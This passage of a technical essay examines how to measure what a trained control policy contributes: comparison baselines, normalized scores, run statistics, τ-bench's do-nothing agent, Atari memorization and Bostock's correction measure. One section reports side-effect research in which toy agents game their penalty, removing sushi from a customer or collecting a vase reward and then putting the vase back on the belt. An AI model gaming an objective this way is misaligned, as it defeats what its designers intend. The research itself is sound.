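B = (I − Q)⁻¹R,

in which each row is a starting state, each column is an absorbing state, and each entry is the probability of ending there. Adding up a row of (I − Q)⁻¹ gives the average length of a run. If the run has a deadline of T steps, the sum stops early, and the probabilities are (I + Q + … + Qᵀ⁻¹)R.

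For the random walker, Q is a 9×9 matrix with 0.6 for each move right and 0.4 for each move left. R has only two nonzero entries: 0.4 from cell 1 into the trap and 0.6 from cell 9 into the target. Changing the comparison policy changes the numbers in Q and R but not the rest of the calculation.

| Policy | Success on the slope | Average steps until the run ends | Success within ten steps | Success without the slope |
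|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right (trained) | 100% | 5 | 100% | 100% |
| Stay put | 100% | 25 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Random: left or right | 88.4% | 19.2 | 26.1% | 50% |
| Random: left, right or stay | 94.3% | 22.1 | 21.4% | 50% |
| Always left | 0.1% | 8.3 | 0.1% | 0% |

The time limit can change which comparison policy is harder to beat, even when the trained policy, the slope and the definition of success stay the same. With unlimited time on the slope, the trained policy is 11.6 percentage points better than random steps to the left or right and no better than staying put. With a ten-step deadline, staying put does worse than random steps because it succeeds only if the slope pushes the walker at least five times, while a random policy's own steps can happen to take the walker to the goal.

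Even a random policy can be defined in different ways, depending on which actions it chooses from. Adding "stay" to the list of actions raises the success rate from 88.4 to 94.3 percent, because the walker spends fewer steps working against the slope.

The corridor's policy is a table with one action per cell, so the equivalent of an untrained network is a randomly filled table that stays fixed. The walker can never move left out of a cell whose entry is "right" or "stay", so it can reach the trap only if cells 1 to 5 all contain "left", which happens in one table out of 243. Averaged over all tables, the success rate is 99.7 percent, higher than for a policy that draws a new action at every step. An untrained network could do much worse, since it may respond similarly to neighboring cells. If each network picked one action for the whole corridor, a third of them would always choose left,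 and the average success rate would be 67 percent.

An earlier checkpoint can also mislead. Suppose that halfway through training the policy had learned to choose "right" in cell 5 but still chose "left" everywhere else. The walker would never get below cell 5, so it would reach the target in every run, but in 901 steps on average. Someone who looked only at success rates would conclude that the second half of training achieved nothing.

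Choosing "right" five times in a row is also a fixed schedule, and "right" is the best of the three constant actions. Both comparison policies therefore match the trained policy exactly. This is the correct result if the question is whether the policy needs to observe the walker's cell.

### What counts as doing nothing

Researchers trying to prevent AI systems from causing unwanted side effects have worked on the same problem for years. One approach lowers the agent's reward more the further the current state is from a *baseline* state. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) explains that the baseline is meant to describe what happens by default, not what should happen. It is used to filter out changes that the agent did not cause.

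The *starting-state baseline* compares the present state with the one in which the agent began. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a toy sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. One penalty they tried penalized the agent for every state that had become harder to reach than it was at the start. No action can bring the sushi back once the customer eats it, so the agent was penalized for the meal and learned to take the dish off the belt.

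The *inaction baseline* is the state the environment would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent leaves it alone. In another toy environment, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. With the same penalty, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and put it back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*.

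The *stepwise inaction baseline* is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at the last step only. It penalizes each change once, so the agent has no reason to undo its work, and it avoided both problems in these experiments. In its simplest form, though, it misses delayed effects. One step after an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. The remedy is to compare two futures in which the agent does nothing from then on, one with its last action and one without it.

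Under this remedy, if an agent opens the front door to go shopping, the open door belongs to the baseline from the next step onward. The agent then gains nothing by closing the door, though its owner would want it closed if wind might come in and knock over a vase. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, conclude that the existing baselines either allow both good and bad offsetting or prevent both.

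Doing nothing can also be disastrous. A driver who stops steering on a winding road will crash, so under the stepwise baseline an agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in a car that would have been wrecked anyway. Lindner and colleagues point out that comparing with inaction from the start doesn't help if the agent took over a car that was already moving. They call designing a safe default for continuous control an open problem. Following the road would be a better default than letting go of the wheel, but it is hard to define without referring to the task. In the discussion of Vika's post, Alex Turner, who introduced the stepwise baseline, suggested training a "dumber" policy to represent what normally happens. Designers would then have to choose another comparison policy instead of finding a neutral default.

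Some of these faults matter only during training. Measuring a finished policy against inaction will not make it start putting vases back on belts. But the starting-state baseline is as misleading in evaluation as in training. In the corridor, it would credit the policy with all the distance between cells 5 and 10, including any steps the slope caused. The crash is also a problem in evaluation, because almost any driving policy looks essential compared with one that lets go of the wheel.

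The difference between replacing one action and replacing the whole policy also applies here. If the walker stays put for one step and then follows the trained policy again, it loses 0.8 steps on average, because the slope moves it anyway a fifth of the time. Adding up these losses for the five cells gives 4 steps, although a walker that stays put for the entire run loses 20. If the walker instead stays put at every later step, as in the comparison of two futures, each "right" saves 4 steps and the total is 20. An investigator who replaces single actions therefore has to specify which policy the walker follows afterward.

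Another advantage of replacing the policy for the whole run is that the result does not depend on anything the agent does, as *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* notes for the inaction baseline. A stepwise comparison covers only the states the trained policy reaches, so it may never show what would happen in the states a worse policy would reach.

Comparing two particular states means little in a chaotic environment, where any movement eventually changes the weather. Lindner and colleagues worry that a penalty would then discourage all actions equally. An evaluator can avoid much of this problem by comparing how often the system reaches the target set. That frequency may stay the same even if the details of every run differ.

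### Putting scores on a common scale

Tasks often have different units, such as meters walked and points scored, so researchers like to convert results into a normalized score:

normalized score = (trained − random)/(reference − random).

A policy no better than random scores 0, and one that matches the reference scores 1. Raffin and colleagues use their tuned oscillators as the reference, which lets them combine results from five simulated walking and swimming tasks. A policy that beats the oscillators scores above 1 but may still be worse than the best possible controller.

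The formula works badly when random actions already come close to the reference. Suppose the reference in the corridor is "always right" and a new policy reaches the target in 94 percent of runs. If the random policy chooses between left and right, the new policy scores (94 − 88.4)/(100 − 88.4), or about 0.48. If the random policy can also stay put, the score is about −0.04. Adding one random action therefore moves the new policy from about halfway between random and the reference to slightly below random. If the formula uses staying put as the baseline instead of random actions, the denominator is zero and the score is undefined.

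Other ratios have similar problems. Zhang considered dividing the best simple controller's reward by the trained policy's, but this ratio is meaningless when the reward can be zero or negative. Zhang treats it as undefined when the trained policy's reward is within 0.5 of zero, which excludes 97 of 874 robots. Anything that improves the trained policy also lowers the ratio, even if the simple controller's performance is unchanged. An investigator should therefore publish raw success rates next to any normalized score, and also compare times when most policies succeed.

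### How many runs, and which ones

Some starting states are harder than others, and some runs are unlucky. If the two policies face different starts, part of the difference between them will be chance. It helps to give both the same starts and, in a simulator, the same random events. For results X and Y from the two policies,

variance of (X − Y) = variance of X + variance of Y − 2 × covariance of X and Y.

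When a difficult start hurts both policies, their results have a positive covariance and the difference between them becomes less noisy.

Using the same random seed is not always enough to match the runs. A random comparison policy also draws numbers, and if it shares a generator with the simulator, every later event will change. In the corridor, the investigator could choose in advance the steps at which the slope will override the action, then run every policy against the same list. With physical robots, the best available substitute is to alternate the policies from the same starting positions, so that a draining battery affects both.

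A comparison policy that fails in every run may still have a nonzero success rate. If its true success rate is p, the probability of seeing no successes in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, so n failures in a row show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. After 100 failures, the rate could still be 3 percent. "Always left" in the corridor has a true rate of about 0.1 percent and would fail in all of 100 runs about 91 percent of the time. If the trained policy succeeds in all 100 of its own runs, the data support only the claim that it succeeds at least roughly thirty times as often. Likewise, a policy that succeeds in all n runs probably has a success rate of at least 1 − 3/n.

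This calculation requires independent runs. Repeating a deterministic simulation a hundred times from the same start gives only one independent result. The right unit depends on the claim. Evaluating a single trained network requires many starts, while claiming that a training method produces good policies requires repeating the training, because all runs of one network are affected by the same chance events in its training. Raffin and colleagues repeat each experiment with ten seeds for this reason. Zhang's robots come from simulated evolution, in which the designs within one search descend from common ancestors, so Zhang counts each search as one independent observation, rather than each of its 60 or so designs.

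Searching for the best comparison controller introduces its own bias. Suppose an investigator tests 48 fixed schedules on ten runs each, and every schedule has a true success rate of 50 percent. There is about a 93 percent chance that the best schedule will succeed in at least eight of its ten runs. The investigator should use one set of runs to choose the schedule and a new set to measure it. Otherwise, the trained policy will be compared with a success rate inflated by chance.

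Several comparisons may be worth running on the same system, since they answer different questions.

| Question | Comparison policy | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system get there with the policy switched off? | No action | Zero commands may mean hovering, falling or crashing |
| Would a steady push be enough? | Best constant action | A poorly chosen constant may work against the task |
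| Does it matter which actions the policy chooses, or only that it moves? | Uniformly random actions | The list of actions and how long each one lasts |
| What did training add to the network's structure? | Many untrained networks of the same shape | A single network may be lucky or unlucky |
| What did the later training add? | Earlier checkpoint | Equal success rates can hide a large gain in speed |
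| Does the policy need its observations? | Best fixed schedule | Low-level controllers may still use feedback |
| Does the task need such a complex controller? | Best member of a restricted controller family | The choice of family and the search budget |

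## What trained policies gained over simple ones in experiments

Researchers have run most of these comparisons on published benchmarks, often because they suspected that a task was easier than it looked. The simple controller sometimes beat the trained one and sometimes achieved almost nothing. When the simple controller did well, it was usually because of a feature of the environment that the trained policy's score could not show.

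### Tasks that begin in a successful state

If a system starts inside its target set, a policy can succeed by doing nothing. This happened in τ-bench, which the company Sierra released in 2024 to test language models as customer-service agents. The agent talks with a simulated customer and can look up or change records in a database, such as an airline's bookings. The benchmark scores a run mainly by comparing the final database with the one a correct run would leave.

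Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that returned only empty responses. It passed 38 percent of the airline tasks and 6 percent of the retail tasks. In the tasks it passed, customers ask for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent is supposed to refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. An empty response also leaves it unchanged, so these tasks start in the state that counts as success.

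An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 35 percent of the airline tasks, slightly below the silent agent's 38 percent. On Princeton HAL's public leaderboard, *TAU-bench Airline*, several models from 2025 did much worse, including GPT-4.1 at 16 percent and DeepSeek R1 at 10 percent. If the tasks were the same, GPT-4.1 must have failed some that the silent agent passed, amounting to at least 22 percent of all the tasks (38 minus 16), presumably by changing records it should have left alone.

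These models had lower overall success rates than no policy at all, but they may still have contributed something. The silent agent fails the other 62 percent of the airline tasks, so any success there depends on what the policy does. All, some or none of the GPT-4o agent's 35 percent could be such successes, and finding out would require a task-by-task comparison with the silent agent. On the forbidden requests, an agent that never replies also gets a perfect score, so a perfect score isn't evidence that an agent understood the rules.

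Several groups have since revised the benchmark without removing this flaw. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, which announces the 2026 version, describes corrections to expected actions and ambiguous tasks. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that 29 of the 50 airline tasks changed. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps 26 of the original 50, excluding tasks with faults such as wrong answer keys or dates in the past. Its listed reasons for exclusion do not include that a silent agent can pass the task.

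In November 2026, Zhang, Bai and colleagues reported in *Veritas* an audit of the success tests in τ²-bench, the successor to the original benchmark. An agent that did nothing received full marks on 23 airline tasks, compared with the 19 implied by the 2025 figure. The correct solution to each of these tasks leaves the database unchanged, and the test checks only the database. In one other task whose solution leaves the database unchanged, the test also checked the agent's messages for required information, so the agent that did nothing failed. Adding a similar check to the other 23 tasks would be one way to fix them.

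Not every benchmark has this problem. Zhang and colleagues also ran a do-nothing agent on 72 computer-terminal tasks from two benchmarks, and it failed all of them.

### Games that repeat exactly

A fixed sequence of actions can do well if the environment repeats itself exactly. In the original version of the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari 2600 games for testing reinforcement learning, each game began in the same state and the same moves always had the same result.

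*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) describes an algorithm called the Brute, which records the sequences of moves it has tried, replays the best one, and occasionally tries a random move in search of a better sequence. It never has to interpret the screen, because the same moves always lead to the same picture. In an earlier test with a different scoring method, the Brute outperformed the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

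To make memorization harder, the paper proposes *sticky actions*. At every step, the game has a 25 percent chance of repeating the player's previous action instead of using the new one. The table compares the Brute's average scores with those of a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns to choose moves from the screen image.

| Game | Brute, exact repetition | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, exact repetition | DQN, sticky actions |
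|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

In the original versions of Asterix and Space Invaders, a memorized sequence of actions scored about twice as much as DQN, so a high score in those games didn't show that a player needed to see the screen. In the other three games, DQN scored higher even when the game repeated exactly, because a good sequence can be hard to find even if one exists.

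The experimenters trained each algorithm again with sticky actions, rather than testing networks trained without them. DQN's steady scores therefore show that it can learn to play when memorization fails, but they don't show how much a network trained on exactly repeating games relies on memorized moves rather than responding to the screen.

An older experiment by Hausknecht and Stone, which the same paper reproduces, suggests that such reliance can be heavy. They evolved some game-playing networks in games that repeated exactly and others in games with some randomness. The first group did significantly worse under mild randomness, while the second scored lower under exact repetition but held up better when conditions changed.

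Sticky actions later became common practice. The software framework in *Dopamine* (2018) turns them on by default, and *First return, then explore* (2020) tested its algorithm, Go-Explore, both with sticky actions and with a random number of idle steps at the start of each game. Idle steps are the weaker safeguard because they change only the starting state. The rest of the game is as predictable as before, and methods like the Brute still do well.

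### A ladder of controllers for soft robots

Success without sensing doesn't always depend on exact repetition, because some bodies move usefully under almost any suitable rhythm. Zhang measured how far this holds in the simulated soft robots described earlier. Each body fits on a five-by-five grid of blocks. The controller can set each active block to between 0.6 and 1.6 times its resting length, and the robot moves only by pushing its changing shape against the ground. The body counts as part of the environment here because it stays the same when the controller changes.

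The robots had to walk on flat ground (Walker), carry a box (Carrier) or go down a staircase (DownStepper). The reward was roughly the distance the robot traveled. In Carrier, it was the average of the distances traveled by the robot and its box, with a penalty for dropping the box. An evolutionary search produced the bodies, and each had its own trained policy, a neural network that senses the body at every step. Zhang compared these policies with three simpler kinds of controller on 119 of the bodies. The table gives the median rewards.

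| Controller | Walker | Carrier | DownStepper |
|---|---|---|---|
| All active blocks hold one constant length | 0.06 | −0.03 | 0.05 |
| All active blocks pulse together | 1.26 | 0.14 | 1.11 |
| Four-parameter wave, no sensing | 2.96 | 1.08 | 1.80 |
| Trained policy | 6.81 | 1.06 | 3.62 |

A typical robot that held still went nowhere, even on the stairs, so gravity alone did not move it the way it moved McGeer's walking machine. But the robots needed little control to get moving. The wave's median was 43 percent of the trained policy's on Walker and 50 percent on DownStepper, and it was slightly higher than the trained policy's on Carrier. These are medians over many bodies, so the wave may not have matched the policy on every box-carrying robot.

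The trained policies might also have improved with more training. Zhang trained each one for 600,000 steps. When Zhang retrained eight Walker robots for different numbers of steps, their median reward rose from 4.36 after 300,000 steps to 9.26 after 1.2 million. The wave's scores stayed the same because it isn't trained this way, so the table probably understates what training can add, at least on Walker.

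The wave also worked when executed imprecisely. Zhang replayed each robot's best wave with faults such as errors of up to 30 percent in each active block's strength, a delay of four steps, or a clock running 20 percent too fast or slow. The robots kept 95 to 99 percent of their scores. Small errors evidently need little correction for this kind of walking in this simulator, whichever controller makes them.

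In Zhang's main analysis of 874 bodies, a body's trained reward mostly did not predict how it would do under the wave. Trained reward accounted for 39 percent of the variance in wave scores on Walker, 33 percent on Carrier and 10 percent on DownStepper. Measurements of the body's geometry, such as its height and the spread of its active blocks, were poor predictors too.

The two walking robots compared earlier are an extreme case. Their trained rewards differ by only 0.2 percent, but one scores 2.8 times as much as the other when the wave's timing follows the blocks' positions, and less than the other when the timing follows the software's numbering. Zhang found 649 pairs of Walker robots whose trained rewards were within 1 percent of each other and whose ranking under the wave reversed when the timing rule changed.

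Over all 874 bodies, the two waves produced only moderately similar rankings, with rank correlations of 0.50 to 0.63 depending on the task (1 would mean identical rankings). Adding a second, faster wave to the position-based one changed the ranking much less, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92. What set the timing affected the rankings more here than a modest increase in the controller's complexity did.

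Zhang warns against reading the wave's score as the body's share of the work. Replacing the trained policy also removes whatever it had learned to exploit about that particular body, so the score depends on both the body and the declared family of controllers. On one of the two walking robots, the position-based wave earns 56 percent of the trained policy's reward and the number-based wave earns 16 percent. Reading these scores as shares would credit the same body with two very different contributions, even though the trained policy is the same.

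The choice of tasks and bodies also favored simple controllers. After a pilot study, Zhang dropped a jumping task because no random body moved forward under any feedback-free drive, and a climbing task because the trained controllers didn't learn it. The evolutionary searches selected some of the bodies for their reward under a simple rhythmic drive rather than a trained policy. The scores therefore may not be typical of robots in general.

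The study also used one training algorithm, fixed friction and gravity, and no physical robots. Each type of evolutionary search ran only two to five times per task.

Designers could still use the measurement to choose between bodies. In eight searches that had selected for trained reward alone, Zhang looked at the bodies within 5 percent of the best reward and chose the one that did best under the wave. Each chosen body's trained reward was at most 0.10 below the best. In six of the eight searches, the chosen body also did better than the highest-reward body under a different simple controller, which Zhang had not used to make the choice. One chosen body's trained reward fell from 9.05 to 2.02 when Zhang trained its policy again, so Zhang recommends retraining before building such a robot.

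### Oscillators against trained networks

Raffin and colleagues had made a similar comparison in 2023 on five simulated robots that are standard tests for reinforcement learning. Their oscillators, described earlier, move each joint in a planned rhythm without using observations. They compared the oscillators with several learning algorithms, including soft actor-critic (SAC), which was the strongest overall, and proximal policy optimization (PPO), which is widely used. Every algorithm trained for a million steps, and the last column shows the oscillators' results after a search three times as long.

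| Robot | SAC | PPO | Oscillators | Oscillators, longer search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,514 | 796 | 1,235 | 2,130 |
| Half-cheetah | 10,538 | 1,770 | 2,400 | 4,003 |
| Hopper | 4,039 | 1,817 | 1,241 | 2,056 |
| Swimmer | 240 | 334 | 356 | 357 |
| Walker | 3,192 | 1,817 | 1,508 | 2,500 |

The oscillators beat SAC only on the swimmer. On the other four robots, their reward was 23 to 47 percent of SAC's. They did better than PPO on the ant, half-cheetah and swimmer, and worse on the hopper and walker. The paper lists identical PPO results for the hopper and walker, so one of those entries may be a mistake. The oscillators had about a dozen adjustable parameters, roughly 800 times fewer than PPO and 27,000 times fewer than SAC.

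The robots differ in how much coordination they need. The swimmer's score fell from 356 to −82 when all its joints had to move in step. The ant's score fell only from 1,235 to 1,167 when its joints moved in step at a single frequency. The standard rewards for some of these robots include a bonus for staying "alive", so a good part of the ant's score may come from not falling over.

If a robot does well with oscillators, its body and joint controllers can turn a simple rhythm into movement. The trained network may still work differently, for example by relying heavily on its sensors. Raffin and colleagues tested this in simulation by adding noise to one sensor, fixing its reading at zero, or fixing it at a large constant value. SAC's performance dropped quickly. The other algorithms also did worse, though PPO and a method with simpler policies held up best. The oscillators were unaffected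 because they don't read sensors.

SAC used the sensor but didn't need it. When Raffin and colleagues trained SAC with noise on that sensor, it learned to ignore the reading and still performed well. A policy can therefore depend on an observation it doesn't need, so a drop in performance after a sensor fault does not show that the task requires the sensor.

Random shoves, however, worsened the oscillators' performance, because the oscillators cannot detect a shove or recover from a fall. Raffin and colleagues accept that more demanding conditions require feedback, and suggest combining it with a planned rhythm.

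SAC and the oscillators were also tested on a real four-legged robot about the size of a cat, with springs between its motors and legs. In simulation, the robot walked at 0.81 meters per second with SAC and 0.55 with the oscillators. The real robot walked at only 0.04 meters per second with SAC but reached 0.36 with the oscillators, the fastest walk recorded for that machine. SAC had learned rapid, jerky commands that worked in the simulator but not on the hardware.

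The same trained policy did better than the comparison policy in simulation and far worse on the physical robot, so a gain measured in simulation can't be assumed to hold on hardware. The experiment deliberately left out the usual techniques for preparing a policy for hardware, such as varying the simulator's physics during training, so it does not show that networks trained with those techniques would perform worse than oscillators.

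### Networks with random weights

Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020) found in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing* that a network with random weights can succeed even though, unlike an oscillator, it has no useful rhythm built in. For each of five classic control tasks, they generated 10,000 random networks in each of three small designs and ran every network 20 times without training it.

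In CartPole, a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. Among random networks with no hidden layer, the simplest kind tested, more than 3 percent scored above 195 out of 200, the usual threshold for solving the task. At a rate of 3 percent, a hundred random networks have a 95 percent chance of including at least one solution. Oller and colleagues concluded that CartPole is too easy for testing sophisticated learning algorithms.

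The other tasks were harder. The table shows the best average score among the 10,000 random networks, which slightly overstates that network's performance because it was probably lucky in some of its 20 runs.

| Task | Goal | Best random network | Usual threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Keep a pole upright | 200 | 195 |
| MountainCar | Rock a weak car up a hill | −120.2 | −110 |
| MountainCarContinuous | The same, with adjustable force | 96.1 | 90 |
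| Acrobot | Swing a two-link arm upward | −72.8 | −60 |
| Pendulum | Swing up a pendulum and balance it | −635.3 | −140 |

In MountainCarContinuous, only the largest of the three network designs, which had two hidden layers, passed the threshold, and the best network without a hidden layer scored zero. Removing biases (constant inputs) also helped in most cases. A network's design can therefore make success more likely even before training.

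A network that solves CartPole contributes a great deal, even though such networks are easy to find by guessing. About 97 percent of the simplest random networks fail, so a working network's success rate is about 97 percentage points above the average for random ones. In the corridor, 99.7 percent of randomly filled policy tables reach the target with unlimited time, so most of the success there does not depend on which policy is chosen.

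*Weight Agnostic Neural Networks* (Gaier and Ha, 2019) went further and searched for network designs that work without trained weights. The method gives every connection in a network the same weight and tries several values, such as −2, −0.5 and 1. It keeps designs that do well on average, with a preference for simpler ones, then modifies the designs it kept by adding nodes or connections or by changing how a node responds to its inputs. After many rounds, the best designs can do the task with a wide range of shared weights.

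The tasks were swinging up and balancing a pole on a cart, walking on two legs over uneven ground, and driving around a racetrack. The table compares the average rewards of the evolved designs with those of ordinary networks.

| Task and design | Each weight random | One random shared weight | Best shared weight | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole, evolved | 57 | 515 | 723 | 932 |
| Pole, ordinary | 21 | 7 | 8 | 918 |
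| Walking, evolved | −46 | 51 | 261 | 332 |
| Walking, ordinary | −129 | −107 | −35 | 347 |
| Driving, evolved | −69 | 375 | 608 | 893 |
| Driving, ordinary | −82 | −85 | −37 | 906 |

With a random shared weight, the evolved design earned more than half of its fully trained reward on the pole task. The ordinary network earned almost nothing under the same conditions, so the environment alone does not explain the evolved design's reward. Gaier and Ha's search tested designs on the task and kept the best, which stored the learned skill in the connections instead of the weights, so the result does not show that these tasks need no training. An investigator who counted only the weights as the policy would attribute this skill to the environment.

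The evolved designs also failed when each connection received its own random weight. Gaier and Ha explain that the size of the weights matters little but their consistency matters a lot, especially the consistency of their signs. The driving network also benefited from a separate, pretrained network that reduced each image to 16 numbers.

*Learning to Act through Evolution of Neural Diversity in Random Neural Networks* (2023) also leaves the connection weights untrained. They stay random, and the search trains the network by adjusting its individual neurons instead. On the same pole task, the most successful version with simple neurons scored 892, using 396 adjustable numbers.

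### When random play reveals the best action

A random policy can score badly and still contain enough information to find a perfect one. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) studied this in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* using *Q-values*. An action's Q-value under a policy is the expected total reward from taking that action now and following the policy afterward.

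In the corridor, for example, suppose the walker chooses one action in cell 5 and moves left or right at random from then on. It reaches the target 92.8 percent of the time if the first action is "right" and 83.9 percent of the time if it is "left". "Right" has the higher value in every other cell too, so comparing random outcomes once and always picking the action with the higher value produces the trained policy.

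Laidlaw and colleagues studied 155 deterministic environments, including Atari games, levels from other video games, and small grid worlds. They listed every state each environment could reach, sometimes tens of millions, and calculated the random policy's Q-values exactly. In 104 of the environments, always choosing the action with the highest Q-value was optimal.

This property also helped predict when learning succeeds. It held in 80 of the 95 environments where PPO found an optimal policy within five million steps, but in only 24 of the 60 where PPO failed. Laidlaw and colleagues then built a simple algorithm that tries each action, follows it with random actions many times, and keeps the action with the best average result, looking a few steps further ahead where necessary. In more than half of the environments, this algorithm found an optimal policy in fewer steps than DQN.

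In such an environment, good first moves tend to lead to better results even if the player is careless afterward. This makes the right policy easier to learn, but we can infer little from it about how much the policy contributes in use. Acting at random may still almost always fail, and the policy built from the Q-values may need a different action in each of millions of states.

Action values estimated from random play can also favor the worse action. Suppose one action gives a reward of 0.1 immediately, while another leads to a reward of 1 only if the player makes the right choice from four options three times in a row. A random player collects the larger reward once in 64 attempts on average, so the second action's estimated value is about 0.016. A policy that chooses by these values always takes the smaller reward.

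The original study covered only deterministic environments, where a fixed sequence of actions is enough. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, used sticky actions to add randomness to all 155 environments. Choosing the actions with the highest values under the random policy still achieved at least 95 percent of the best possible return in more than half of them, so the property is not merely a side effect of determinism.

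He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards*, proved that for one class of problems, always choosing the action with the highest value under random play leads to a right answer if one is reachable. In these problems each action has a fixed outcome, each sequence of choices leads to a different state, and the only reward comes at the end, for a right answer. An action's value under random play is then the probability of ending with a right answer after taking it, which is above zero exactly when at least one right answer is still reachable. So if a right answer is reachable from the current state, one is still reachable after the action with the highest value, and repeating the choice leads to a right answer.

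A language model writing out a solution to a math problem fits this description, since each new piece of text extends the solution in one definite way. He and colleagues used the idea to train language models on math. On three sets of competition problems, their method's first-attempt success rate was 8.2 percentage points higher than that of existing training methods.

Their method starts from a model that has already learned from large amounts of text and uses it to estimate the values. Truly random text would almost never contain a correct solution, so the values would be above zero in theory but far too small to estimate by sampling. The proof shows that a simple rule can find the answer once the values are known, but estimating them depends largely on the model's earlier training.

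## Disturbing the system to see what the policy corrects

These comparisons all replace one policy with another for a whole run. They show how much the outcome depends on the policy, but not whether the policy reacts to what happens during the run. Suppose two robot arms pick up a cup equally often. One tracks the cup, while the other repeats a memorized movement toward the spot where the cup always stands. Both arms would beat a motionless arm by the same margin, and an investigator could tell them apart only by moving the cup.

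Recovery from a disturbance isn't enough to show that the policy corrected it either, because a ball in a valley also rolls back to the bottom after a push. The investigator needs to know how much of the disturbance would have disappeared if the policy hadn't reacted to it.

### Replaying actions from an undisturbed run

J Bostock, who has written about how to measure optimization, proposed a measure that isolates the reaction. With the policy as one part of the world and the environment as the other, it compares three runs:

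1. An ordinary run, in which the investigator records every action.
2. A run that starts with a small change to one variable in the environment, and in which the policy responds as usual.
3. A run with the same change, in which the environment receives the actions recorded in the first run. The policy's response is *frozen*, so it cannot react to the change.

The investigator then picks a later time and measures how far the second and third runs still deviate from the first:

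correction in bits = −log₂(|deviation with the policy responding| / |deviation with its response frozen|).

A score of 1 means the policy's reactions halved the deviation that would otherwise have remained. A score of 0 means they made no difference, and a negative score means they increased the deviation. Bostock uses natural logarithms, which changes only the unit.

Bostock's first example is a thermostat. The room temperature R and the thermostat's signal S follow

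R′ = R − kS,

S′ = R − 25,

where 25 is the desired temperature and the prime marks the value one step later. Bostock started the room at 35 with k = 0.01, then raised the starting temperature by 0.001. With the thermostat responding, the disturbed room ended at the same temperature as the undisturbed one. With frozen signals it stayed 0.001 warmer throughout, because this model room never loses heat by itself. Solving the equations shows that the thermostat shrinks the deviation to about 1/25,000 of its original size in 1,000 steps, which is worth 14.6 bits. With k = 0.02 the score is about 29.7 bits, so a thermostat that acts twice as strongly scores about twice as high.

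The size of the disturbance doesn't affect the score in this model. Neither does the weather, since all three runs have the same changes in outside temperature, and their effects cancel in the subtraction.

Real heaters and coolers have a maximum output, so Bostock also tried a thermostat that adjusts its output only between 24 and 26 degrees and heats or cools at a constant rate outside that band. The score stays at zero until the temperature enters the band, even though the thermostat is working at full power. A room that starts slightly warmer gets exactly the same cooling as the undisturbed room, so freezing the response changes nothing.

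Bostock also applied the measure to the Lorenz system, three linked equations that settle at a single point under some settings and behave chaotically under others. Even when every variable converged, the measure was negative for one way of dividing the variables into controller and controlled, meaning that the part treated as the controller was slowing convergence. For another division, the two deviations had opposite signs, so the logarithm of their ratio was a complex number. This is a flaw in Bostock's formula, which lacks the absolute values used above.

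### Splitting the correction between policy and environment

The next calculation is not Bostock's, but it applies the same three runs to the simplest possible feedback loop. Let x be the distance from the target and u the action, with

x′ = ax + u and u = −kx.

The number a describes what the environment does to the distance in one step without any action, and k is the strength of the policy's response. If someone adds a small deviation to x and the policy responds, each step multiplies the deviation by a − k. If the actions are frozen, u is the same with and without the disturbance, and each step multiplies the deviation by a. As long as neither factor is zero, the total reduction per step therefore splits exactly into two parts:

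−log₂|a − k| = −log₂|a| − log₂|1 − k/a|.

The first term on the right is the environment's contribution, and the second is the policy's. The last two columns of the table show how much of a deviation of 1 remains after ten steps.

| a | k | Total bits per step | Environment | Policy | Left with the policy responding | Left with frozen actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.001 | 0.35 |
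| 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.00 | −0.26 | 1.26 | 0.001 | 6.2 |
| 0.9 | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.15 | −0.08 | 0.60 | 0.35 |

The first two systems recover at the same rate, so watching them recover can't distinguish them. In the first, the environment would remove the deviation without the policy, but more slowly. In the second, the environment makes deviations grow, and the policy has to more than cancel that growth for the system to recover. The third system converges in spite of its policy.

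The first two rows could describe the same machine. Suppose a robot's body alone multiplies deviations by 1.2, a low-level controller adds −0.3x and a trained network adds −0.4x. The policy contributes 0.85 bits per step if the low-level controller counts as part of the environment (first row), and 1.26 if it counts as part of the policy (second row). McGeer's walking machine has no policy to freeze, so all of its recovery comes from the environment. Its errors in walking speed shrink to 70 percent of their size at each step, a contribution of 0.51 bits.

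When the state has several dimensions, the policy's measured contribution can depend on the disturbance. Consider a cart with position p and velocity v, where p′ = p + v and v′ = v + u, and a policy that applies u = −0.25p − v. If the cart's position is shifted by 1, the policy reduces the position error to 0.31 in four steps, while frozen actions leave it at 1, so the correction is 1.7 bits. If the velocity is changed by 1 instead, the position error after four steps is 0.5 with the policy responding and 4 with frozen actions, a correction of 3 bits.

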